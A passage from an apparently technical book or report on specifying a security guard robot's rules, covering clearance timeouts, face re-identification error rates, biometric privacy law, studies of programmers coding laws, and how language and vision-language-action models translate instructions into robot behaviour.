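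Zancanaro and colleagues gave 30 psychology students, none of them programmers, short descriptions of a smart home with matching rules, and asked them to work out what the rules would do. The students were right 64% of the time when the rules began with "if", and 79% of the time when the rules used "when" for events and "while" for states. Half the students had also read that the system checks its rules repeatedly. Seven of these 15 answered correctly about a faulty "if" rule, compared with two of the other 15. The explanation helped, but the groups were small and more than half of those who read it still got the answer wrong.

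"When" may be a poor choice of word. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) tested 85 Italian speakers who were not programmers. They tended to prefer "when" for events, but the word did not help them tell events from states. According to Andrao's doctoral thesis, they correctly recognised an event 94% of the time if the rule began with "as soon as", 64% with "if" and 43% with "when", which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. In *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a smaller study of 11 people that the thesis also covers, one participant took "when" to mean the moment somebody starts talking, but later took it to mean the whole time that it rains. The Italian words may not behave exactly like the English ones, but an owner who wants a single question would do better to write "as soon as someone comes into view".

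People also make this mistake in working automations. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) reports that some users confused a command that waits for a trigger to fire with one that waits for a condition to be true. In the factory, that confusion would cause false alarms. The scanner usually detects a pass before the robot has asked for it. If the program waits for the event "a pass comes into range", that event won't occur, because the pass is already in range. The robot would report an employee whose pass it had read a few seconds earlier.

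### A rule with a memory

Repeated triggering stops if the action makes its own condition false. "A person is in view" is still true after the robot has asked its question. "A person without clearance is in view" becomes false as soon as the person passes the check. The repaired rule can therefore keep the state reading, which covers closing time, and add a record of clearance. The robot should question person *p* if all of these are true:

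- It is after hours.
- *p* is inside the building.
- *p* is not cleared.
- The robot is not already waiting for *p*'s answer.
- The robot has not already reported *p* to the human guard.

Person *p* counts as cleared at time *t* if:

- *p* passed a check at an earlier time *s*;
- *t* − *s* is less than a limit *L*; and
- nothing has happened since *s* that ends the clearance.

A shorter version, "ask unless cleared", would loop again. A person isn't cleared until they answer, so software that checks its rules ten times a second would start the question ten times a second. Someone who fails the check is never cleared, so the robot would keep asking them. It needs a different instruction for that person, such as to keep them in view until the human guard arrives.

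The limit *L* turns an event (passing a check) into a state that lasts for a set time. Huang and Cakmak propose the same technique for home automation, where "the doorbell rings" could become "the doorbell rang in the past 2 minutes".

Their experiments also suggest that owners will forget the limit unless they are asked for it. They told the 42 participants to keep the heating off as much as possible, but to set it to 72 °F whenever the temperature outside fell below 40 °F. Of the 42, 33 wrote a rule to set the heating but no rule to turn it off, and only 6 wrote both. Some people seem to expect a lasting action to undo itself. When asked about a rule that set the thermostat "if it is snowing", 15 of the 42 thought the heating would go off when the snow stopped. An owner who writes "mark anyone with a valid pass as cleared" may likewise assume the mark disappears by itself. If it doesn't,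 a worker dismissed in March could still be cleared in June.

### How long clearance should last

The patrol route sets a practical minimum for *L*. On a twenty-minute circuit, the robot passes a worker at a fixed bench 24 times in an eight-hour shift, and the limit determines how many of those times it questions the worker.

| Limit *L* | Questions in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 |
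| 1 hour | 8 |
| 4 hours | 2 |
| 8 hours | 1 |

A limit shorter than the lap time has no effect, because the clearance always expires before the robot returns. If somebody later slows the patrol to one lap in 70 minutes, the one-hour limit stops working too, even though nobody changed the clearance rule.

A long limit has the opposite problem, because a person cleared by mistake stays cleared until it expires. A correct clearance can also become outdated before then. A contractor who has permission to stay until ten and passes a check at 9:45 would remain cleared until 1:45 under a four-hour limit.

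Ending a worker's clearance when their shift ends is closer to what a human guard does. The robot then needs a staff roster that somebody keeps up to date. It also needs to allow a few minutes' grace, or it will question a worker who finished at ten and is still closing the last box at five past.

It also makes sense to end clearance when a person leaves the building, since the robot can't determine whom they met outside or whether they still work there when they return. But the robot will miss most departures if it has to detect them itself, so the doors need sensors that can identify who went out. The owner must also decide whether clearance lasts through a short absence, because otherwise a worker who steps outside to smoke five times a night would have to answer five extra questions.

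Permission to be on the warehouse floor doesn't include the restricted cage where expensive goods are kept, so the robot should ask again there. It is better to record a person's clearance separately for each area than to cancel their floor clearance when they enter the cage. If the robot cancelled it, a worker allowed in both places might be questioned in the cage and again on returning to the floor. With separate records, the robot asks about the cage once and keeps the earlier answer about the floor.

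### Recognising the same person

All of this assumes that the robot can tell whether it has already cleared the person in front of it, a task called re-identification. The robot may fail to recognize a cleared worker (a missed match) and question them again needlessly, or it may mistake a stranger for a cleared worker (a false match) and let them pass.

*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) explains how NIST, the US standards institute, measures both errors for face recognition. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to return that person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone not enrolled that return a match. The second rate applies to a search of the whole list, so each extra name adds another chance of a false match.

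In an invented example, forty workers have passed a check, and the robot meets each of them four more times during the night. If it fails to recognize them in 2% of those 160 meetings, it asks about three needless questions a night (160 × 0.02 = 3.2). When a stranger arrives, the software compares them with all forty workers. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. The robot would therefore let about a third of strangers pass unquestioned, even though each comparison is 99% accurate.

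The errors probably aren't independent. A stranger wearing the same yellow vest as the staff may resemble all forty of them or none. If each comparison still has a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one false match could be anywhere from 1%, if the false matches always occur together, to 40%, if no two ever do.

Removing people from the list reduces the risk. With only 20 cleared workers on it, the stranger's chance falls from 33% to 18%, assuming independence. Workers whose clearance has expired or who have gone home should therefore come off the list promptly, even though most would pass another check.

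Like the person detector, the matching software applies a threshold to a score, and moving the threshold makes one kind of error less common and the other more common. The rates in this table are again invented, with 40 cleared workers and 160 repeat meetings.

| Threshold | Missed matches | False match per comparison | Needless questions a night | Chance that a stranger passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
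| Strict | 10% | 0.1% | 16 | 4% |
| Middle | 2% | 1% | 3 | 33% |
| Loose | 0.5% | 5% | 1 | 87% |

To bring the stranger's chance of being missed down to 1%, the false match rate for each comparison would have to be about one in 4,000. Most owners would probably accept some extra questions to get closer to that rate, because a needless question does less harm than a burglary. But owners can't choose sensibly from a setting labelled "match threshold 0.7", so the developer needs to show how many questions a night and how many missed strangers to expect from each option.

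*Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) describes a similar choice for a robot that follows one particular person. Its threshold favours missed matches over false ones, because a robot that loses its leader can stop, while one that makes a false match follows somebody else. The test used one set of images in which the software had to pick out the right person, and another in which that person was absent and it had to pick nobody. A security firm could repeat this test in the warehouse, with the usual lighting and work clothes. It would have to use the full list of cleared workers, because a test with one person to remember doesn't show how false matches add up across forty workers.

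The robot may take ten pictures of a stranger as it drives up. If a match in any one of them counts, the chance of a false match rises from 33% for one picture to as much as 98%, although the real figure would be lower because pictures taken moments apart tend to share errors. Requiring the pictures to agree reduces the chance of a false match. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* favours agreement on the top-ranked identity over a score threshold for deciding whether a person is on the list. A stranger who resembles a different worker in each picture would fail this kind of test.

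None of this works with the factory robot's infrared camera. A person-shaped blob may be enough to track someone across a room, but it contains little to distinguish one worker from another an hour later. Following the instruction not to question anyone twice therefore requires a better camera as well as another rule. If the robot has the rule but fails to recognise a worker, the failure is syntactic, although to the worker it looks the same as a semantic one.

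### The people it asks twice

The three needless questions a night could all fall on one of the forty workers. If the robot recognises 39 workers every time and fails with the other in four meetings out of five, the overall rate of missed matches is still 2%. That worker has to prove their right to be there about three times a night, in front of colleagues who are never asked. They could reasonably take it as an accusation, and it would be worse if the robot failed mainly with people of one skin colour. The specification should therefore limit the rate for each worker as well as the average.

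Repeated questions can also weaken security. Workers who have answered five times may stop answering. If the robot's rule is to alert the human guard after 20 seconds of silence, the guard then gets many alerts about workers and may start to ignore the alerts.

A robot that remembers faces also subjects its owner to biometric privacy law. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to inform people and obtain their written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows the use of biometric data to identify people only under listed exceptions. Staff can sign a release in advance, but the robot has to analyse an intruder's face without one to check whether it matches a stored face.

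The Illinois law has also raised the problem of how to count repeated scans. In 2023, in a case about employees' fingerprint scans, the state's supreme court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. The following year the legislature amended the law so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation when damages are calculated.

An owner can avoid much of this by having the robot remember radio tags instead of faces. Each tag has its own number, and a visitor who satisfies the human guard could receive a temporary one that expires at the end of the visit. The record would hold a tag number, an area and an expiry time. The robot would still let through a burglar carrying a stolen tag.

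## How differently people code the same rule

Two programmers given the instruction "question anyone you see" may well write different rules. One might let a worker's clearance last an hour and the other until the end of the shift, and both could fairly say they had followed the instruction. Some of the best measurements of such differences come from law, where programmers at least start from a written rule.

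### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Woodrow Hartzog, who later co-wrote the papers on semantic failure, helped run one of these experiments in 2013. With Lisa Shay, John Nelson and Gregory Conti of the US military academy at West Point, Hartzog asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit. They called the resulting paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an “experiment in the law as algorithm”* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks for the task. They all received the same speed data, taken from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and a file with the speed limits along the route. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the drive lasted an hour and that each programmer worked alone on a program that counted violations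 and issued mock tickets.

The students worked in three groups. One had to implement the letter of the law, and another had to implement its intent. The third worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy.

The number of tickets for the same drive ranged from none to one for every sensor sample above the speed limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) puts the upper end at more than 500 tickets for the one-hour trip. That route had at most two police cars on any given day, and often none. Ars Technica reports that programs by students who coded the letter of the law, in particular, issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

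This happened even with exact data, because the programmers still had to decide what to count. An invented example shows how much the result depends on that decision. Suppose the limit is 50 mph and the sensor records these speeds, one second apart: 49, 51, 52, 50, 51, 53, 57, 58, 52, 49.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each sample above 50 | 7 |
| One for each unbroken run above 50 | 2 |
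| The same, but a dip of one second does not end the run | 1 |
| One for each run more than 5 mph over the limit | 1 |
| One for each run more than 10 mph over the limit | 0 |

All of these programs do their arithmetic correctly. The first program makes the penalty depend on the equipment, because doubling the sensor's sampling rate would roughly double the number of tickets for the same driving. If the Prius recorded one sample a second, 500 tickets would mean just over eight minutes above the limit.

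The programmers also had to choose a tolerance. Police officers usually allow 5 to 10 mph over the limit, according to Ars Technica, but the posted number doesn't include that allowance. In the experiment, the car went over the limit on hills even with the cruise control set to exactly that speed, so a program with no tolerance would fine a driver who was trying to comply.

The specification for Grimm and colleagues' factory guard robot has similar gaps. It allows at most one false alarm in a given number of patrols. Suppose the robot's camera takes ten images a second and the robot mistakes a coat stand for a person for three seconds. A developer who counts encounters would record one false alarm, while one who counts images would record 30, so the same robot could pass or fail its acceptance test.

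Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The exception wanted a hidden exemption for herself. The programmers easily recognised a bad rule once they pictured themselves as the driver. That may be harder when the rule concerns a job or situation they don't know.

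### A bankruptcy law in fifteen versions

The spread of tickets shows that the 52 programs disagreed, but not how many were wrong, because a speed limit alone doesn't specify what counts as one offence. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) chose a rule that let them count errors. They gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code that lists debts bankruptcy does not cancel. It covers debts from fraud, domestic support such as alimony and child support, and certain educational debts. A court can still cancel an educational debt if repaying it would cause "undue hardship".

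Courts consider each debt separately, and that part of the meaning is undisputed. Someone who owes both child support and student loans must keep paying the child support but may get relief from the loans. But "undue hardship" is vague, and courts use two tests for it, one stricter than the other.

Each team had to build a web tool that asks people about their situation and predicts whether the excerpt applies to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student who had professional legal experience. The teams could use the internet and had up to five hours, and all finished early.

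| What the tool does | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a legal expert (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| **The undisputed part** | | |
| Advises correctly on each kind of debt | 1 | 1 |
| Gives wrong or incomplete advice | 8 | 5 |
| **"Undue hardship"** | | |
| Leaves the user to interpret the phrase | 6 | 0 |
| Borrows a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Drops the hardship exception | 1 | 0 |
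| Makes the courts' tests stricter | 0 | 5 |
| Sends the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Thirteen of the fifteen tools were therefore wrong about the part of the law that has a clear answer. Several teams concluded that people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan or enrolling in a school. One participant said this didn't seem right but was what the text appeared to say, and the team followed it. Other tools stopped asking questions as soon as the user mentioned child support, so a user who also had student loans would never learn about relief for those loans.

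The guard robot's sample rule for "approach", given earlier, makes the same mistake easy. In the first step, the robot looks for a valid pass and comes no closer if it finds one. Only the last step deals with people lying on the floor. If a programmer had the robot skip the remaining steps after the first match, it would read a collapsed worker's valid pass and drive on. Each step is sensible on its own, and testing one condition at a time would not reveal the problem.

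### What the legal experts changed

Adding a legal expert made the teams more careful. The law students spent a median of 31 minutes researching the law online, compared with 7 minutes for the computer scientists. All six mixed teams recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous, and none of the other nine did. Three of those nine had found the stricter of the courts' tests in their searches but left it out.

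Recognising the ambiguity led the law students to a different error. They believed that software needs sharp categories, so most replaced the courts' vague terms with narrower ones that seemed easier to code. Many swapped a "minimal standard of living" for the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities. Judges have been more generous, allowing for small pleasures such as a television or a pet. Six of the fifteen tools were stricter than the courts, and five of those six came from teams with a legal expert.

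An expert on guarding could easily oversimplify the robot's rules in the same way. If asked what "acting suspiciously" means, an experienced guard might say "standing in one place for more than five minutes" because a robot can measure that, even though the guard would never apply such a rule to a driver waiting for a delivery.

The mixed teams also lost some of the legal experts' knowledge when turning it into code. Most of the legal experts gave their partner an outline or flowchart, which often didn't specify what the tool should do after each answer or how it should handle someone with several debts. The computer scientists filled the gaps by guessing. They also tended to treat the written outline as final and resist spoken corrections. One law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question, but the computer scientist replied that any problem must be in the outline, and they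 left the tool unchanged. In half of the mixed teams, the legal expert took no part in testing.

In the one mixed team that got the structure right, the law student asked how the program's files fitted together and eventually wrote the instructions as if-then branches. The computer scientist asked about the court cases the law student read aloud, and the answers led them to refine the design. Among the teams without a lawyer, the successful one was a pair who disagreed about the text until one of them looked it up on a consumer law organisation's website and persuaded the other.

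One correct tool in six is not clearly better than one in nine, but with so few teams the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It does show that having a legal expert does not guarantee a correct tool.

The participants did not notice the errors. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put their tool on a website that gives legal advice to the public. Fifteen of the computer scientists would also have let court clerks record its output as the official outcome of a case. None of the law students agreed to that, but because the tool missed nuances, not because they had found wrong answers. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused.

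### Checking a specification by reading it

The warehouse owner might not catch such mistakes by reading the finished specification. Researchers who write specifications in logic often call them "interpretable", meaning that people can understand them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone but the authors.

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 people, including volunteers from the general public and specialists in formal methods. The test used signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and time windows to the operators G ("always") and F ("eventually"). For the guard robot, G₍₀,₂₀₎ (*d* > 1.4) would mean that the distance *d* to a person stays above 1.4 metres throughout the first 20 seconds.

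In each of 30 cases, each participant saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements. To win, a blue player had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into a red player. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

On average they got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored 50% on average.

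The participants did lean towards that answer. Most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An owner might check the guard's patrol rule in the same way. The owner might read "Always eventually return to the loading bay", picture a robot doing regular rounds, and approve the rule without noticing that it also allows the robot to return only once a year.

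Unfamiliar symbols were not the main difficulty. The specifications appeared as formulas, English text or decision trees. People preferred the English, but they were not significantly more accurate with it. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

People with training do better on narrower tasks. Siu and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which students on a specification course correctly interpreted the symbols of Z, a formal language, 89% of the time. They correctly interpreted logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

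Another study, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023), tested students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, the kind used in the patrol patterns. They made many mistakes translating English into formulas but tended to do well translating formulas into English. Some left out an "always" or "eventually", or added one that didn't belong, and some misunderstood "until".

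"Until" can mean different things in English and temporal logic. In the usual version of the logic, "*p* until *q*" requires *q* to happen at some point. If the rule is "stay with the intruder until the human guard arrives" and the guard never comes, the robot breaks the rule even if it never leaves the intruder, though most English speakers would blame the guard.

Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Unsurprisingly, participants were right more often than in the capture-the-flag test, since they had only two answers to choose from and one sequence to check instead of every possible plan. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that participants were again weakest on the negative cases. Right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every set of sequences except one, in which the sequences broke the formula.

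The developer of a guard robot has to translate from English into logic, the direction that produced more mistakes. Having a colleague translate the formula back into English might catch a missing "always", but it would help the owner less, because the owner still has to imagine everything the sentence permits. Siu and colleagues suggest giving people several specifications to choose from, or showing them examples of the behaviour a specification allows, but they have not yet tested either idea.

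### From statutes to robots

A security firm could provide better working conditions than these participants had. Many were students, the bankruptcy teams had only an afternoon, and nobody required proper engineering practice. Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. A firm can also watch its robot at work. It would notice within minutes that the robot kept questioning the same packer, as a police force would notice 500 tickets from one commute. But the firm could easily go months without noticing a mistake that occurs only when two conditions are met at once, such as a valid pass and a person on the floor.

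In other ways, a robot's programmers have a harder job. The speed-limit programmers had exact numbers, but a guard robot's detector gives uncertain scores, so the robot's programmers would also differ over thresholds and safety margins. The closest evidence from robotics is the pattern-matching test by Menghi and colleagues, in which two readers often disagreed about missions that neither had found ambiguous.

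A robot's programmers can ask the owner what an instruction means, whereas programmers coding a law can't ask the legislature. But people ask only about choices they notice, and none of the nine teams of computer scientists noticed that "undue hardship" was open to interpretation.

The obvious remedy is a more detailed written specification, which the third group in the speed-limit experiment received. It let people who had thought about the law, rather than individual programmers, make choices such as what counts as one offence. Reports of the experiment give the range of tickets only for all 52 programmers together, so it is unclear how much the specification narrowed that range. The researchers favoured this approach and, according to Robohub, warned against leaving such decisions to outside contractors. They wanted someone with the authority to make rules to decide instead. For the guard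 robot, that would be the warehouse owner.

A detailed specification makes programs more alike, but not necessarily more correct. The outlines in the bankruptcy experiment were also specifications, and the computer scientists sometimes followed them even when the lawyer who had written them objected. A mistake in the guard's specification would likewise reach every robot the firm sells. A review before release may not catch it, since readers tend to approve what they are shown.

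Disagreement between programmers can help reveal gaps in the owner's instruction. The firm could have two programmers code it separately and run both programs on the same recorded night. If one robot questions the forklift driver three times and the other only once, the firm has a question for the owner. Matching results would be less informative, because programmers can make the same mistake, as several of the bankruptcy teams did about fraud and student loans.

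## Language models as translators of instructions

In the speed-limit and bankruptcy experiments, people translated the rules into code. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, can now do much of this translation for robots. A warehouse owner can type "question anyone you see after hours", and a model will turn the sentence into a formula, a program or a series of movements. The model's training text includes a great deal about guards, warehouses and manners, so the model may also fill in details the owner left out.

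This ability is recent. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that in 2009 roboticists explained that they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws "are in English". Earlier systems each handled a small part of the problem. In 2010 Kollar, Tellex and colleagues gave a robot models of motion verbs such as "follow", "meet" and "avoid", which scored how well a possible path matched a command. In 2020 Chen, Tan and colleagues used a language model to fill in words missing from instructions, such as the container in an order to pour some water.

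### Formulas

One option is for the model to write a formal specification, which a planner or a checking program then enforces. In temporal logic, the owner's sentence might become:

G ((after hours ∧ person in view ∧ ¬cleared) → F ask)

The symbol ¬ means "not". Under the formula, whenever the robot sees someone without clearance after hours, it must ask for a pass then or later. The model added the idea of clearance, which the owner never mentioned. The formula omits the building's wall and any stopping distance. It also sets no deadline, so the robot could ask tomorrow. It has no names for individuals, so a robot that sees two people and questions only one of them satisfies the formula.

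An engineer can find all these gaps because the planner has to obey only the written rules. But the capture-the-flag test by Siu and colleagues showed that finding them is still hard.

Enforcing a formula is easier than writing a correct one. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes SELP, a system that translates safety constraints from English into temporal logic and stops the language model from producing plans that break them. In drone navigation, SELP reached a safety rate of 95.2%, compared with 37.6% for GPT-4 without such constraints. Safety Chip, which *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists among similar systems, checks each action that a model proposes against temporal rules, blocks violations and prompts the model to try again. Both systems enforce only the constraints that someone has stated.

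### Programs

A model can also write an ordinary program. Code as Policies, a 2023 system that Bajrami and colleagues describe, showed that language models can produce Python code that calls a robot's perception and control functions. For the guard robot, such a program might look like this invented example:

```
for person in people_in_view():
    if after(18, 0) and not person.cleared:
        drive_to(person.position, stop_at=1.0, speed=1.5)
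        ask(person, "May I see your pass?")
```

The owner gave no numbers, so the model had to choose the time, distance and speed that the program's functions need. Some of the owner's implicit assumptions are therefore now parameters that anyone can look up and change. A missing rule is harder to notice. These four lines contain no rule about people in the street, and a reader would have to think of the street to realise that.

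Numbers that seem sensible individually can also be wrong in combination. A robot with the braking performance assumed earlier needs 2.69 metres of separation at 1.5 metres per second, so it should not still be moving that fast when it is one metre from someone.

In many newer systems, the model issues commands one at a time while the robot works, choosing the values afresh each time, rather than writing a program in advance. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that works this way, calling navigation functions or other control software as tools. A log can record every value, but only after the model has chosen it. If the robot stops at 1 metre on Monday and 1.4 metres on Tuesday, engineers have no line of code to correct.

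The owner can put the site's rules in the model's prompt, but that doesn't guarantee the robot will follow them. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tested a language model that plans for a crew of robots. Giving the model a registry of the robots' skills raised the share of its actions that matched real skills from 51% to 96%, but the system still sent 23% of faulty steps to the robots and blocked none of the test faults. With the same prompt and a separate check that had to approve each step, the system blocked all eight faults and nothing it should have allowed.

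### Movements without a written rule

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It learns mainly from recorded demonstrations and stores the resulting assumptions in the network's millions or billions of numbers. If the people who gave the demonstrations always stopped two metres from others, the robot may do so too, but that distance isn't written anywhere in the software. An engineer has to watch the robot in many situations to find out how close it will come to people. Changing the distance usually requires retraining the network.

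Some researchers have given these networks an internal representation of what the robot is trying to do. In *Act with Intent*, a 2026 paper on this approach, the network computes its intent again at each step and uses it immediately. It cannot "accept a correction stated as what it should be trying to do", so an owner couldn't correct such a robot by telling it that its job is to watch the street and not to question people there.

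Looking inside the network can also mislead. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes tests in which the instruction named a different visible object from the one that usually went with the scene. All the policies (networks that control robots) mostly picked up the usual object, even though simple classifiers could accurately identify the requested object from the networks' internal activity. The instruction was present in the network but rarely controlled the movement. Similarly, an engineer who found "stay indoors" inside the guard robot's network could not conclude that the robot would stay indoors.

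A human guard without orders knows to wait, but a robot may start moving anyway. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six versions of vision-language-action (VLA) networks empty, meaningless or impossible instructions in simulation. In two versions of GR00T, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out but not whether it started to move. Additional training stopped one policy from completing tasks nobody had requested, but did not reliably keep the robot still.

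The movement can be dangerous as well as unnecessary. *OGAM* (2026) reports a test of OpenVLA, an older policy, on 87 new instructions. The policy completed none of the 24 that a language model had classed as feasible. In 43 of the 87 episodes it carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead, and 13 episodes produced unrequested hazards. For example, when told to "put the rack in the stove", it turned on a stove and left it unattended.

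In the same test, a human reviewer disagreed with the language model about whether 13 instructions were feasible. Most of these disagreements were about whether "put X in Y" requires X to be inside Y when Y isn't a container.

Newer robots often combine the approaches. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a system in which a reasoning model plans the steps and talks to people, while a vision-language-action model moves the robot. A guard robot built this way might have a readable plan, such as "go to the person and ask for a pass", but the distance, speed and side of approach could still be encoded in the network that carries it out.

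### What people leave out as tasks grow

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how much of a task people put into words. They showed 50 college students, aged 20 to 27 and with no experience of robots, videos of a simulated robot arm doing 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, sorting food by colour and clearing up toys. For each task, the students wrote what they would say to another person to get it done, which produced 750 instructions. Xu and Wu chose a human listener because people may speak more literally to a robot.

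They divided each task into events, such as moving one object to one place. An event has three components: an action, an object and a destination. For a task with *K* events, they calculated three ratios:

- Coverage = components that the instruction expresses in some way / 3*K*
- Groundedness = components that it identifies directly / 3*K*
- Decomposition = events that it describes separately / *K*

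Suppose someone wants a banana, an apple and an orange moved into a bowl, and says "put the fruit away". There are three events, one for each fruit, and each has an action, an object and a destination, which makes nine components. The instruction gives the action for all three events. It also covers the three objects, but the listener has to look around to see what fruit there is. It omits the bowl. Coverage is therefore 6/9, or 0.67, groundedness is 3/9, or 0.33, and decomposition is 1/3, because one phrase covers all three events.

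The students' instructions became more compressed as the tasks grew:

| Events in the task | Average words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Two | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Three or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The number of events at least tripled between the first row and the last, but the number of words rose by only 74%. The students still mentioned most of what mattered, but they left the listener to work out which objects they meant and to divide the job into steps.

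How much they compressed an instruction also depended on the task. When the events had little in common, 63% of instructions listed them one by one, compared with 12% when a single rule covered them all, such as putting every black object in the bin. For jobs with an obvious purpose, such as clearing up, 55% of instructions stated only the intent. "Guard the warehouse" also states only the intent, and it covers far more than three events.

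### What each omission costs

Xu and Wu used the students' instructions to identify the ways instructions differ, rather than giving them to robots. They then had a language model write controlled versions for 120 simulated tasks. The main policy, π0.5, attempted each task ten times with each type of instruction.

| Instruction | Success | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| **All 120 tasks** | | |
| Gives every action, object and destination | 38.0% | – |
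| Describes objects and places in a way that depends on the scene | 35.2% | 2.8 |
| States the outcome instead of the action | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Leaves out the objects and destinations | 26.9% | 11.1 |
| States only the intent | 22.8% | 15.2 |
| **Tasks with several events** | | |
| Lists every event | 23.5% | – |
| Groups events under one verb | 15.9% | 7.6 |
| Describes the objects as a set | 13.1% | 10.4 |

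The drop in percentage points understates the effect of compression on longer tasks, because the policy was already failing most of them. Describing the objects as a set reduced the policy's successes on longer tasks by 44%, while stating only the intent reduced its successes across all tasks by 40%. The comparison is slightly uneven because only 50 of the 56 longer tasks allowed a set description. Success fell to 2.9% when an instruction gave only the intent, named no objects and treated them all as a set.

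Two other policies, π0-FAST and Cosmos3-Edge, showed the same pattern. Across all three, each event that the instruction did not describe separately lowered performance by 4.4 to 5.2 percentage points. Each missing action, object or destination lowered it by 3.6 to 4.8 points, and each component that the robot had to identify from the scene lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.6. Performance therefore fell least with phrases such as "the bowl on the left" and most with the kind of summary that people prefer for long jobs.

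Complete instructions were not enough either. All three policies did better when Xu and Wu gave them the same fully specified commands one at a time instead of all at once. The success rate of π0-FAST on longer tasks rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. Returning the arm to its starting position between commands added 11.8 points for π0.5 and 5.8 for Cosmos3-Edge, probably because the policies had seen that position more often in training.

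Part of this gain may be hard to get outside a simulator. Xu and Wu decided when to issue the next command by checking the simulator's own record of whether each event was complete. A real robot has to judge that from its cameras. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is right 57.4% of the time when it sorts video frames into five levels of progress on a task.

The study also gave each instruction directly to the policy that moved the arm. A reasoning model could first expand "clear the table" into separate commands, which would probably recover much of the loss.

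The experiment does not test social norms. The tasks consist of moving objects, and a robot succeeds if the objects end up in the right places. The score does not depend on how close the robot comes to a person, whether it has permission to touch something or whether it has already asked the same question. The instruction "go to the man outside the window and ask for his pass" could score 1.00 on all three ratios because it gives the action, the target and the place, even though it would send the guard robot into the street.

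### Tests of common-sense hazards

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test for unstated rules more directly. In the first, Sermanet and colleagues define semantic safety as the many common-sense constraints that nobody could list in full. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or point a knife at someone. They used AI models to add hazards to photographs of ordinary rooms, drew other cases from hospital injury reports, and asked models whether an instruction was undesirable. With the best set of written rules in its prompt, a model agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time.

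The right answer often depended on the robot's job. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler robot clearing the dining table.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used harder tests. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging how an action would affect the danger was only 74%. GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and Claude was 27% less accurate.

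The models did worst when they had to apply a physical limit to a picture. In a typical task, the prompt included the most weight the robot could lift, and the model had to point to the objects within that limit. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke the limit given in the prompt.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models control a robot doing practical jobs. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with multi-step spatial planning and social understanding, both of which a guard robot needs. Extra training for robotics didn't raise their scores.

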